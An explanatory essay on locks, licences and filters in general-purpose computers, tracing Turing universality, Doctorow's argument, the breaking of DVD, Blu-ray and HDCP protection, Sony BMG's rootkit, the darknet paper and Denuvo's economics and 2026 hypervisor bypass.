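# Restrictions built into general-purpose computers: locks, licences and filters

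## Why a general-purpose computer is hard to restrict

A general-purpose computer can run any program it has the memory and time for. Laptops, phones and games consoles all contain one, as do most modern printers, radios and cars. Since the 1980s, companies and governments have tried to make these machines block particular programs, files, images or tasks. For example, record labels wanted players that would not copy songs, and console makers wanted consoles that ran only games they had approved. Similar controls now exist or are under discussion for AI models and the chips used to train them.

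A technical lock is hardware or software that stops a device's owner from doing something the device could otherwise do. A filter is a program that inspects content or requests and blocks those its rules forbid. A licence is conditional permission from a company or a state to make, sell, program or use a device. Circumvention means getting around a lock or a filter by any method.

### One machine, any program

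The earliest electronic computers were easy to restrict because each did one kind of job until somebody rewired it. Colossus, which British codebreakers used from February 1944, held no programs in its memory. Operators had to change its plugs and switches to set it a new task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. They had to do the same with ENIAC, a 1945 American machine for calculating artillery tables.

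The mathematician Alan Turing had described an alternative in 1936, an abstract machine that reads its instructions from the same memory that holds its data. Engineers call such a machine a stored-program computer. The first working general-purpose electronic one, the Manchester "Baby", made its first calculation on 21 June 1948 with a program of seventeen instructions. From then on, changing a computer's job meant writing different numbers into its memory.

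A computer's instructions are literally stored as numbers. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. In memory this instruction is the ten-digit number 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Nothing in those digits marks them as an instruction rather than, say, a bank balance. This makes it hard to keep data and programs apart, and a flaw that lets outside data into the place where the machine reads its instructions also lets an outsider program the machine. *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (2021) reports an accidental flaw of this type in a design for a universal Turing machine, which is about the simplest model of a computer, published by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1967.

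Turing's paper also explains universality. Any machine that moves in distinct steps from one state to another can be completely described by a table listing the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. A digital computer that has this table can work out each step the machine would take, and so can imitate it. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process, because one computer with enough storage can carry out all of them if given the right programs.

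An emulator is a program that imitates another machine. Early in 2025 a high-school student put one inside a six-megabyte PDF file. When a reader opened the file in the Chrome browser, the emulator imitated a processor and started Linux, a full operating system, on it. Linux took 30 to 60 seconds to start, more than a hundred times longer than normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Minimal Linux OS runs in a 6MB PDF document in Chrome*. So a manufacturer who approves only a document viewer may also be allowing many other programs to run.

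The hundredfold delay shows a limit of the theory, which covers whether a computer can reach an answer but not how quickly. The argument from universality therefore does not apply to restrictions that make a machine slow or give it little memory, or to some restrictions on what a program can access. The Linux inside the PDF can calculate whatever any other Linux can, but the browser still controls which files and devices it reaches.

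### Doctorow's argument

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner, drew political conclusions from this at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, in December 2011. *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) starts from the rule of thumb that a law can remove a feature from a complex thing, which tends to have a special purpose, but not from a simple, general-purpose thing such as a wheel. This rule serves lawmakers well. If somebody shows that hands-free phones make driving dangerous, a parliament can ban them from cars, and a car without the phone is still a car. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but no parliament would redesign the wheel to stop them, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

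A computer is complex, like a car, but it is also general-purpose, so one use can't be removed from it the way a phone can be removed from a car. A spreadsheet program, for example, is a set of numbers in memory rather than a part of the machine, and it runs on the same circuits as every other program.

From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. Doctorow was still making this point in late 2025. "Turing-complete" is the technical term for a universal machine, and Pluralistic's *The internet was made for privacy*, from his newsletter, denies that there is any such thing as "Turing-complete minus one".

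2. A maker who wants a restricted machine therefore ships a complete computer and adds software that overrules its owner. This software has to hide from the owner or resist removal, as did the copy-protection program that Sony's music CDs secretly installed on customers' PCs.

3. Computers are replacing other devices, so the demand for such software will spread far beyond the music and film industries. Williamson (2012), in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, a summary for the Software Freedom Law Center, treats this as half of the problem: an aeroplane is now a computer that flies, and a hearing aid a computer that people put in their ears.

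4. Bans on particular programs or messages will nevertheless be "wholly ineffective as a means of prevention and remedy". What they will produce is hidden control software on computers, and surveillance and censorship on networks.

Doctorow offered radios as an early case. Radio regulation assumes that a radio's properties stay as the factory set them. A software-defined radio uses a program where older sets used circuits, so new software can turn a baby monitor into a transmitter on air-traffic frequencies. He said the American telecoms regulator had already asked for comments on whether to require such radios to be housed in locked-down computers. He also said that design files for converting the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, to fully automatic fire first appeared openly in 2011, and he expected 3D printing to raise "real grievances". He admitted that some future programs would alarm him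 too, and said the lobbies that wanted them stopped would be far stronger than Hollywood.

He was right about the demand, at least for printers. By 2026 New York and California both had laws intended to stop 3D printers from making guns (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*; Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). But *How Laws Restricting Tech Actually Expose Us to Greater Harm*, an essay with a similar argument that a mailing list circulated in 2014 under the name Infowarrior, predicted that criminals would soon get round any anti-gun code in a printer. It also predicted that the owner would be left with a machine that had a deliberate blind spot where malicious software could hide.

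The claim that nobody can subtract one program from a universal machine is about as firm as any in computing. An engineer can build a circuit that does one fixed job, but that device is no longer a general-purpose computer. The claim that bans will be wholly ineffective is much weaker, because it does not follow from universality. The forbidden ability is still somewhere in a universal machine, but whether owners can reach it, how long that takes and how many will try are separate questions. Millions of people could own a console for years with most of its abilities out of reach.

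"Wholly ineffective" is therefore a bold claim about what happens in practice. A single lock that kept out nearly all owners for a product's useful life would refute it. The relevant evidence is how long each restriction held, how many people got past it, and what burdens it placed on everyone else.

### An adversary who owns the device

The argument for expecting locks to fail depends more on who the attacker is than on universality. Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number, the key, and the scrambled file is useless without it. *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (Doctorow, 2004) explains that in the usual setting, a sender and a receiver have the key and an attacker does not. The attacker may know the scrambling method and may even intercept the message, but the message stays secret as long as the key does. A shopper who sends a credit-card number to an online store relies on this.

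The maker of a music player might promise record labels that the device will play a song but not copy it. The song arrives encrypted, so the player needs the key to decrypt and play it. The customer therefore has the encrypted song, the method for decrypting it and, somewhere inside the player, the key. Doctorow's talk to Hewlett-Packard's researchers, *drm talk for hp research* (2005), describes a situation with only two parties, a sender and an attacker "who is also the intended recipient of the message".

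Security researchers call this adversary the man at the end. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) defines such attackers as having full control over the systems on which they study the software. They can run the player's program in a simulator, halt it at any instruction, change what it does next, and open the case. They have as much time as they like, and usually nobody is watching. A bank, by contrast, keeps its servers behind a locked door and can cut off a stranger who guesses too many passwords.

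Basile and colleagues write that cryptographic techniques with strong guarantees exist, but they slow software down by orders of magnitude and are rarely practical. The protections that companies use aim to delay attackers and raise their costs. Special hardware helps somewhat. But according to *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020), off-the-shelf processors offer limited protection against an attacker with a lab, and when someone breaks a hardware defence, the maker can seldom repair the devices that depend on it.

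A lock can be worth paying for even if it only delays users. The publisher of a game that earns most of its money in the first weeks may be content with a lock that lasts two months. Doctorow rejects the comparison of locks to speed bumps, arguing that ordinary users need no skill because they only have to search for a copy that a more skilled person has already unlocked. This argument is strong for a song, which is the same for everyone, but weaker where each owner would have to repeat the work on each device.

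The maker also has more and more to prevent. Once the song is encrypted, the maker has to stop the owner from saving the decrypted version and from finding the key. Then it has to stop owners from sharing decrypted songs, explaining how to extract keys, and publishing the keys. Doctorow counts five problems in all. Most of them concern what people send and tell each other, which no design for a music player can control, so the industry asked legislators for help.

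### Firmware, hashes and signatures

The player's firmware, the stored software that starts and controls its hardware, also needs protection. It responds to the buttons, decrypts the song and sends the sound to the headphones. An owner who could replace the firmware could install a version that also saves the decrypted song to a file.

One defence uses a hash, a short number of fixed length that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash. The maker could store the hash of the approved firmware in the player and have the player refuse to start anything else, but the player would then reject the maker's own updates. Ordinary hashes are also poor at recognising music, because the same recording saved at slightly lower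 quality has an unrelated hash.

Digital signatures solve the problem of updates. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a file. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. The maker signs each new version of the firmware, usually by signing its hash. The player contains the public key, checks the signature at start-up and refuses to run firmware that fails the check.

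The key that decrypts the song has to be inside the player, where a determined owner may find it, but the key that signs the firmware never leaves the maker. To get around the firmware check, an owner has to make the player skip it, replace the public key, or exploit a mistake in the approved firmware that lets data run as a program. Other things being equal, then, locks on programs should last longer than locks on content.

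### Kinds of restriction

The music player can illustrate each of the main kinds of restriction, which different parties want for different reasons.

- A lock on content lets a device open a file only on set conditions, as when the player plays a song but will not copy it. Film studios, record labels and publishers ask for these locks. A licence often stands behind them: whoever controls the keys supplies them only to manufacturers that agree to build obedient players.

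- A lock on programs makes the player start only firmware with an accepted signature. Makers of consoles and phones want this partly to keep out malicious software and partly because they earn money from the programs they approve. Regulators take an interest when new software could change what a radio transmits.

- A filter would have the player compare each song with a list of forbidden recordings. Governments, police forces and schools are typical customers for filters, and central banks want copiers that recognise banknotes. A filter can block permitted material and miss forbidden material, and mathematical theorems limit how well any program can predict what another will do.

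- Reduced performance leaves the task possible but makes it slow or poor: the player might copy a song only at low quality. States ask for this when they fear what a rival could do with fast computers or strong encryption. Manufacturers also do it unprompted, to sell similar hardware at different prices. An emulator cannot give back the missing speed, so Doctorow's argument has least force here.

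- A report to a distant party has the player send the record label's server a signed statement of which firmware it is running, and the server withholds the song if the firmware is not on its list. Sellers of films and music want such reports, as do game companies that fight cheating and employers who manage staff laptops. The decision moves to a machine that the owner does not hold. The key that signs the statement, however, is inside the player, and so back in the owner's hands.

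## Copy protection with keys hidden in the player

The DVD brought the design of the imaginary music player into millions of homes. In the mid-1990s, film studios met makers of computers and consumer electronics to agree on one disc format for films. Federal judge Patel, ruling on a later dispute in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), found that the studios feared high-quality digital copies, while the manufacturers wanted protection that added little to the cost of a player. They settled on the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the Japanese companies Matsushita and Toshiba developed. It came into use in 1996.

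### DVDs and the 40-bit key

CSS uses layers of keys. The studio encrypts the film with a title key and encrypts the title key with a disc key. The disc also carries 409 encrypted copies of the disc key, each made with a different player key. Every licensed player contains a few player keys. When a customer inserts the disc, the player uses one of these to decrypt the disc key, then uses the disc key to decrypt the title key and the title key to decrypt the film. If a player key leaks, the studio can in principle leave the copy made with that key off future discs, and players with other keys will keep working.

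No company had a licence to make a DVD player for Linux. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that the licensing body refused Linux developers because they publish their source code, which would have exposed the secret method. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian working with anonymous collaborators, released DeCSS, a Windows program that saved a decrypted film to the hard disk. The licensing body alleged that DeCSS was created by taking apart a software player made by a company called Xing, according to a court brief from the digital-rights group EFF (2003). Parker (1999) reported in *Cease And DeCSS* that the program could process a gigabyte of film in about ten minutes on a PC of the time. The studios sued people who published it, but copies had already spread around the world.

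A few days after the news broke, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that hiding the player keys better would not have made the system secure. CSS keys were 40 bits long, to comply with American export limits on encryption strength. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each disc also carries a value that players use to check whether they have decrypted the disc key correctly. An attacker can use the same value to test guesses without a player key.

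Flaws in the cipher reduced the work of finding a disc key from a trillion guesses to about 34 million steps, and Stevenson's program found one in under 18 seconds on a 450-megahertz Pentium III. He also pointed out that anyone with one working player key could find the others by a similar search, so leaving a leaked key off new discs would have achieved little.

A better cipher would have fixed all of this, but people could still have taken keys out of players. For this reason, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought, in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999), that even a much stronger cipher would have left DVDs exposed.

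### Blu-ray and revocable keys

The next generation of discs came close to testing Schneier's view. From 2006, Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its keys were 128 bits long, too long to find by trial and error. Its designers expected some keys to leak and included a practical way to revoke them.

In a small version of this system, eight players sit at the ends of a branching tree, and each holds six keys. From these, a player can calculate a group key for "everybody except player 3", another for "everybody except player 5", and so on, but never the key for the group that leaves that player out. To revoke player 3, the studio uses the "everybody except player 3" key on new discs, and the other seven players can still open them. According to a reader's comment under *AACS* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information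 Technology Policy, real players hold 253 keys each, in trees with 22 levels of branching.

While no player needs to be revoked, the studio uses a group key that excludes an empty position in the tree. Every player in that tree can calculate this "processing key", so anyone who extracts it from one player can unlock all the discs that rely on it.

In December 2006 a member of the Doom9 web forum called muslix64 broke the AACS copy protection by extracting keys one disc at a time. In February 2007 another member, arnezami, extracted a processing key that opened every disc then on sale, as Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) reported. The key could be written in only 32 characters. Moderators at the news-sharing site Digg removed posts that contained it, users revolted, and the owners then said they would defy the cease-and-desist letter they had received, according to Fox News.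 By early May thousands of websites had published the key (Smalley, 2007, *AACS group will fight bloggers*).

The AACS group could put a new key on later discs, but it could not protect discs already sold. By 30 May somebody had published the new key too. Boing Boing (2007) concluded that an attacker needs only one mistake, in whichever player has the weakest protection. Revocation was still an improvement on CSS, because attackers had to find another key after each change. But it did not keep the keys secret, and AACS was defeated within a year of its launch although nobody had broken its cipher.

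### The contract that comes with the keys

After 1999, CSS no longer stopped a determined copier, but the studios kept using it. According to Patel, they took about $12.5 billion from DVD sales in 2007. This doesn't show that CSS prevented copying, because nobody knows what sales would have been without it. CSS also gave the studios a say in what manufacturers could build.

A company that wants to sell DVD players gets its keys by signing a standard contract with the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a non-profit body that represents the three industries. Applicants cannot negotiate the terms, and they see the technical specifications only after signing. More than 300 companies had signed by 2009. According to the specifications, one aim of CSS is to allow playback only on devices whose makers have accepted terms that protect copyright owners.

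Compliance rules state what a device may do. For example, a DVD player must respect region codes, which stop a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another. Robustness rules, which set how hard the device must be to alter, require player software to withstand debuggers and decompilers, tools programmers ordinarily use to examine a program. Princeton CITP's *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications* expresses doubt that anybody can write software that meets this requirement.

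DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement* forbids reverse engineering of CSS. A licensee may show the keys to only three employees for each type of product, unless the licensee gives notice that it wants more. It must keep paper documents containing the keys or algorithms in a locked safe when nobody is using them, and staff must sign in and out of the room. From November 2000 the annual fee was $15,000 for most types of product, according to DVD CCA's *News Archive*.

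The Kaleidescape case shows how much power this gives the licensor. Kaleidescape, a Californian company with a CSS licence, sold a home film server that copied DVDs onto its hard disks, with the CSS encryption intact, and played them from there. The cheapest system cost $27,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Kaleidescape escapes*, 2007). DVD CCA sued for breach of contract in December 2004, objecting that the owner could play a film without the disc, which might have been rented or borrowed (Los Angeles Times, *State appeals court rules against Kaleidescape in DVD case*, 2009).

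Kaleidescape won at trial in 2007 after arguing that its licence did not mention the document on which DVD CCA relied, which was among the documents it had received only after signing. Audioholics reported that DVD CCA almost immediately proposed a new clause requiring the physical disc to be in the machine. The clause proved unnecessary, because in 2009 an appeal court held that the document did bind Kaleidescape (Loeb & Loeb, *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc*, 2009). The trial court then found a breach in 2012, and the two sides settled in 2014. Kaleidescape systems sold after 29 November 2014 play DVDs only from the disc itself. RealNetworks, which had paid about $30,000 for its licence, fared worse with RealDVD, a program that saved DVDs to a PC. A court halted sales soon after the launch in 2008 and made the ban permanent in 2010.

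Throughout those years anybody with a PC could use free software to make an unencrypted copy of a DVD. The contract could therefore be enforced against identifiable companies that sold products, but not against anonymous programmers. It probably stopped very little piracy, since few people would spend $27,000 to avoid paying for films, and Kaleidescape says its customers buy far more of them than the average household. The contract did stop one type of product, the DVD library on a hard disk. DVD CCA still had licensees in January 2026, when it announced another extension of its reduced membership fees.

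### Encryption on the video cable

Hiding the keys in a player protects very little if the player sends an unencrypted digital picture down a cable. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a system from the chip maker Intel, encrypts the signal between a player and a screen. The two devices may come from different manufacturers, so they need to agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper can read everything on the cable. Standard public-key cryptography can do this, but HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switches of a chip, so they invented a method that needs fewer gates.

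In rough outline, a central authority keeps a secret square table of numbers, the matrix M. Each device gets two vectors, or lists of numbers. It shows its public vector, v, to any other device, and the authority calculates its private vector as M times v. In a toy version, M has two rows, (3, 5) and (5, 2), and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts.

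| Device | Public vector | Private vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (5, 2) |

When somebody connects A to B, they exchange public vectors. Each device then multiplies its own private vector by the other's public vector, number by number, and adds up the results:

- A calculates 3×0 + 5×1 = 5.
- B calculates 5×1 + 2×0 = 5.

Both devices arrive at 5, their shared secret. Any two devices will agree because M is symmetric, meaning that the number in row 1, column 2 is the same as the number in row 2, column 1. An eavesdropper sees only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and cannot compute the secret from them without M or one of the private vectors.

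Now suppose that one person opens both devices and reads out their private vectors. These vectors, (3, 5) and (5, 2), are the two columns of M, so this person has the authority's whole secret. They can forge a device with the public vector (1, 1), which the authority never issued, by adding the two private vectors to get (8, 7). When the forged device is connected to A, it calculates 8×1 + 7×0 = 8, and A calculates 3×1 + 5×1 = 8, so the results match. For the public vector (1, 2), the private vector is the first plus twice the second, (13, 9), which is (2, 9) modulo 11. Two devices with other public vectors would also have revealed M, as long as neither vector was a multiple of the other, but the attacker would have had to solve simultaneous equations.

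The real system has the same flaw with bigger numbers. A public vector contains 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a private vector contains 40 numbers of 56 bits each. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the private vectors of about 40 devices are enough to recover the master secret in seconds, provided the devices' public vectors are sufficiently different from each other. In the team's simulations, 40 random devices met this condition about 30 percent of the time, 44 devices 94 percent and 50 devices 99.9 percent. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker can check whether a set of devices meets the condition before opening any of them.

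The specification did not describe how the authority chose its keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that every method that fits the published protocol has the same weakness. An attacker might not need to take devices apart to get keys, since manufacturers could buy 10,000 pairs of vectors for $16,000. Revocation would not stop someone with the master secret, who could make keys that are on no blacklist or build a receiver that repeats back the public vector of whatever device it is connected to.

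They recommended abandoning HDCP. About five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* reported no apparent change in Hollywood's plans. In September 2010 the master key appeared on a public website, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine (Dark Reading, *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*).

The leak was less convenient for copiers than DeCSS. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quotes a report that HDCP needs special hardware, so the film industry had more to fear from makers of black-market video cards than from a free download. Copiers may also have had little reason to bother with the cable, since they could already decrypt the discs. HDCP stayed in use for nine years after a fatal flaw was published before its master key came out, a long time compared with CSS or AACS. By 2012 HDCP had a version 2, which A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's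 *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) treats as a separate protocol.

### Sony BMG's compact discs

Record labels had a harder problem because compact discs hold unencrypted music and protected discs still had to play in ordinary CD players, so there was no key to hide. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, tried instead to change how its customers' computers treated the discs. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by Halderman and Felten, analyses the two programs the company used. XCP was on 52 titles, or more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 Sony titles, or more than 20 million discs.

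Windows started XCP and MediaMax automatically when a customer put in a protected disc. Once installed, they monitored the CD drive. If another program tried to read a protected disc, XCP replaced the music with noise, and MediaMax made the music sound as if the disc was badly scratched.

The owner of a PC can normally find and delete an unwanted program. To prevent this, XCP included a rootkit, the kind of software intruders use to hide their presence. It hid every file, running program and settings entry whose name began with "$sys$" from Windows' listings. Mark Russinovich found the rootkit on his own machine while testing a rootkit detector he had co-written, and described it on his blog on 31 October 2005. Other software could hide the same way, and at least two malicious programs used the prefix to do so on computers that had XCP.

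MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed itself before the customer saw a licence agreement and stayed installed even if the customer declined. Version 5 also set its file permissions so loosely that any user of the PC could replace its files with malicious code. Sony BMG's first patch for this flaw could itself trigger such an attack. Both programs reported to a company server which album the customer was playing, although the suppliers had said they did not.

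Neither program came with an uninstaller. Public anger forced Sony BMG to offer one for each, but both uninstallers left behind a component that allowed any website to run arbitrary code on the customer's computer. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs, and customers brought class actions.

XCP gave Sony BMG very little protection. A customer could stop the software from installing by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc, and it had no effect on Macs or Linux machines. Halderman and Felten think the industry's decision-makers knew that the discs could not keep songs off file-sharing networks, and wanted mainly to reduce copying between friends and to control uses such as transfer to an iPod. But Apple would not support the protected format, so Sony BMG sent instructions for making an unprotected copy to iPod owners who asked.

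Halderman and Felten trace the recklessness to incentives. The suppliers were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and every PC that ran their software made it easier to sell to other labels. Sony BMG had much more at stake but probably knew less about what the software did. Halderman and Felten also conclude that copy protection on a PC can work better when the owner knows less about the machine and has less control over it. This supports Doctorow's prediction about hidden control software, at least for PCs. Makers of DVD players don't need to deceive owners in this way, because owners never expected to manage the software inside the player.

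### Recording the picture and the sound

All of these systems must eventually let the customer watch the film or hear the song. A camera pointed at the screen can record the picture, and a recorder plugged into the headphone socket can capture the music, without any key. Engineers call this the analogue hole. Recording this way takes as long as playing the film or song and loses some quality, but one recording is enough because digital copies of it lose no more.

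The film industry tried to use its contracts to make copying from analogue outputs harder. The CSS licence requires analogue television outputs to carry two signals, AGC and Colorstripe, which don't affect the picture on a television but spoil it on a video recorder. The rules also forbid players to raise a film's resolution on an analogue output. Neither measure stops someone from filming the screen with a camera. The lawyer Fred von Lohmann, commenting on Princeton CITP's post, saw the restrictions as part of a long campaign to push customers towards encrypted cables. Players of the time could send a high-definition picture over an HDCP connection but only a standard one over analogue cables, so people whose high-definition televisions had only analogue inputs got a standard-definition picture.

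The remaining option was a watermark, a mark in the picture itself that survives re-recording and signals players not to play the copy. DVD CCA asked for proposals in 2001, but its interim board finished its term in July 2002 without choosing one, and in October 2005 the association was asking again. A useful watermark must be too faint for viewers to notice yet very hard to remove. MediaMax used one to recognise its discs, and Halderman and Felten found that converting the songs to MP3 and back destroyed it. Even an indelible watermark would work only in players that check for it, and only a licence or a law can make manufacturers build those.

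## What one successful break is worth to everyone else

Writing DeCSS took skill, but anyone could then download and use it, just as anyone could copy a published AACS key. How much a break harms the maker of a lock therefore depends on how easily and how soon the first person to succeed can share the result.

### The darknet argument

Four Microsoft employees worked through the consequences in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, start from three assumptions:

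1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast channels connect users to each other.

They call the resulting network the darknet. In 2002 the word covered every way of sharing files, including peer-to-peer programs, copied DVDs and passwords sent by email, though many people now use it for hidden websites. The first assumption implies that any protection system will leak popular material, because an expert defeats it or because somebody gets a copy before the publisher protects it. The other two imply that the leaked copy will then reach most people who want it.

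An invented example shows why the first assumption is hard to escape. Suppose each customer has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a usable copy, independently of the others. If five million people buy a film, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000, or about 99.3 percent. If only fifty people have the film, the chance that someone breaks the same lock is about one in 20,000.

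Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to "widely distributed" goods, by which they meant goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They said that military, industrial and personal secrets were not their focus. They also thought goods sold to companies were in less danger, since most companies try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

They then asked what a break on one device gives to the owners of other devices. They called a system weak if the same break works on every device of its class, and strong if knowledge gained from one device is useless on the next. The weak case is usually called "break once, run everywhere", and CSS was their main example. A strong system protects programs that have to run on a particular machine better than it protects films and songs, which play anywhere once decrypted.

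The damage from one break grows with the number of customers who share a secret. A satellite television broadcaster, for example, may send the same key to millions of homes and change it every few seconds. A subscriber who can pass on each key fast enough threatens the revenue from all those homes. According to Biddle and colleagues, cable companies were safer because they could more cheaply send different signals to small groups.

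The third assumption had only recently come true. Until the mid-1990s people mostly shared music and programs by handing tapes and floppy disks to friends, and a copy could take weeks to arrive. Web servers full of MP3 files removed the delay from about 1998, but copyright owners could easily shut them down with legal threats. Napster, a file-sharing service launched in 1999, left the songs on users' own computers but kept a central index. Courts made Napster police the index, and users left as the index shrank. Its successor, Gnutella, had no central operator to sue. But most of its users downloaded without sharing anything, so a few machines supplied most of the files, and lawyers could trace their owners.

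The value of a lock depends on this network. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly, while a weak system would work very well if people could share only within small, isolated groups. Biddle and colleagues called for measurements of how fast copies spread in networks between these extremes. They did not think lawsuits could push sharing back to its old pace, because if the global networks closed, students would share with friends over the internet and popular titles would still spread quickly.

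They also objected to locks on commercial grounds. A song sold as an ordinary MP3 is as useful as a pirated one, but a song that plays on only three computers is less useful. A shop competing with free copies should therefore offer low prices and convenience, and would probably earn more without the lock.

However, the three assumptions imply that a copy will leak but not when. Biddle and colleagues acknowledged that the systems of their day typically went unbroken for months or years, but gave this little weight because the protected material was of minimal interest and was also available unprotected. PC games are a better test, because the big ones are in high demand and earn most of their money soon after release.

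### What twelve weeks are worth

Since 2014 many PC game publishers have used Denuvo Anti-Tamper, a lock made by an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. It ties a game to the buyer's hardware, contacts a server from time to time, and disguises parts of the game's code to slow analysis. Someone who wants to crack the game has to find these checks and remove or disable them. Everyone else can then run the altered copy, but the next game has to be cracked separately.

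Denuvo's record is uneven. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers needed about a month to break the first version. An improved version then held for about a year and a half, until cracks on the day of release became normal in 2017. After Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation in 2018, each game again took weeks or months to crack. From 2020 to 2025 apparently only two people were working on Denuvo, one after the other, and most protected games stayed uncracked. Distribution was as fast as ever in those years, but the darknet lacked people with the skill, patience and free time to crack the games.

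William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate what piracy costs. He studied 86 games with Denuvo that went on sale on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could be misleading if crackers target the best sellers first. But Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others, heise's *Games* reports, so he treated the timing of a crack as random. If one game is cracked in its third week and a similar game stays uncracked, sales of the second show roughly how the first would have sold.

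Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from the number of Steam user reviews and the number of people playing, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. A game cracked in its release week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. App2Top, a trade publication, reports that the loss was about 5 percent for a crack six weeks after release and close to zero at twelve weeks.

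Press reports disagree about the averages. The study's abstract, which TweakTown quotes, gives 20 percent as the mean loss from a very early crack. It also estimates that Denuvo's protection was worth a mean of 15 percent of revenue and a median of 20 percent across the sample. That median equals the loss from an early crack, which would make sense if most of the games stayed uncracked through the weeks that mattered, while a minority were cracked early and lowered the mean.

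This is the best evidence that a lock can pay for itself even if it eventually fails. It has several weaknesses:

- Reviews and player counts are not sales. If every game had the same number of buyers per review, the substitution would be harmless, but the ratio probably varies between games and over a game's life. A crack might also change how many buyers bother to write a review.

- The timing looked random only among games that crackers wanted. TechSpot reports the finding with the condition that piracy groups had shown interest in the title. If they ignored games that were selling badly, the comparison between cracked and uncracked games is less clean.

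- Every game in the sample had Denuvo. The study can say what happens when protection fails early, but a game sold without any protection may do better than that. Some people refuse to buy games with Denuvo, and some may feel justified in pirating them. A study from the Rotterdam School of Management suggests that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it, according to RSM's *Studie*.

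- Publishers choose which games to protect, and presumably choose those they expect people to pirate. The 20 percent figure may not apply to a small game with a loyal audience.

The last two objections are the most serious for a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo at all. They matter less for the narrower finding that late cracks do little harm, which rests on comparing protected games with each other. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo on a game beyond three months, given its technical side effects and its unpopularity.

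Denuvo can cause problems for paying customers that people with cracked copies may avoid. It limits how many machines a buyer can activate, and a single-player game may stop working permanently if the company's servers shut down. Players also complain of stuttering and lower frame rates, although the company denies that Denuvo affects performance.

### The bypass of 2026

In December 2025 a group of developers published a new way to bypass Denuvo, demonstrated on the game Persona 5 Royal. Earlier crackers changed the game itself, but the new method leaves it mostly intact and puts a hypervisor, a layer of software that can control a whole operating system, between Windows and the hardware. When Denuvo checks the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns false information that lets the checks pass, according to HotHardware.

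The man at the end has this advantage because he can run a program inside an environment that he controls. The method also saves labour, since a layer that supplies false information can serve many games with modest changes, whereas removing checks from one game does little for the next. The developers had documented how their demonstration worked, and other groups soon applied it. Big releases of early 2026, such as Resident Evil Requiem and Crimson Desert, were bypassed within hours. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reported that by April a piracy forum listed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets as cracked or bypassed. Pirates had a working copy of Capcom's Pragmata two days before its official launch.

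The bypass put its users at more risk than a normal crack. They had to switch off several of Windows' defences. At first these included secure boot, the start-up process that runs only software with an accepted signature. Later versions worked with secure boot on, but users still had to turn off the check that drivers, the programs that operate hardware, carry a valid signature. They also had to give a stranger's software complete control of the PC. A criminal who found a bug in that software could exploit it almost without trace. Tom's Hardware doubted that many players would turn the defences back on afterwards. Even some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until users no longer had to disable secure boot.

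So one break did not quite work everywhere, because each user had to reconfigure a machine and accept a real risk. That probably put off some people who would have downloaded an ordinary crack. Volckmann's 20 percent comes from years when ordinary cracks were the norm, so it may overstate what publishers lost to the bypass.

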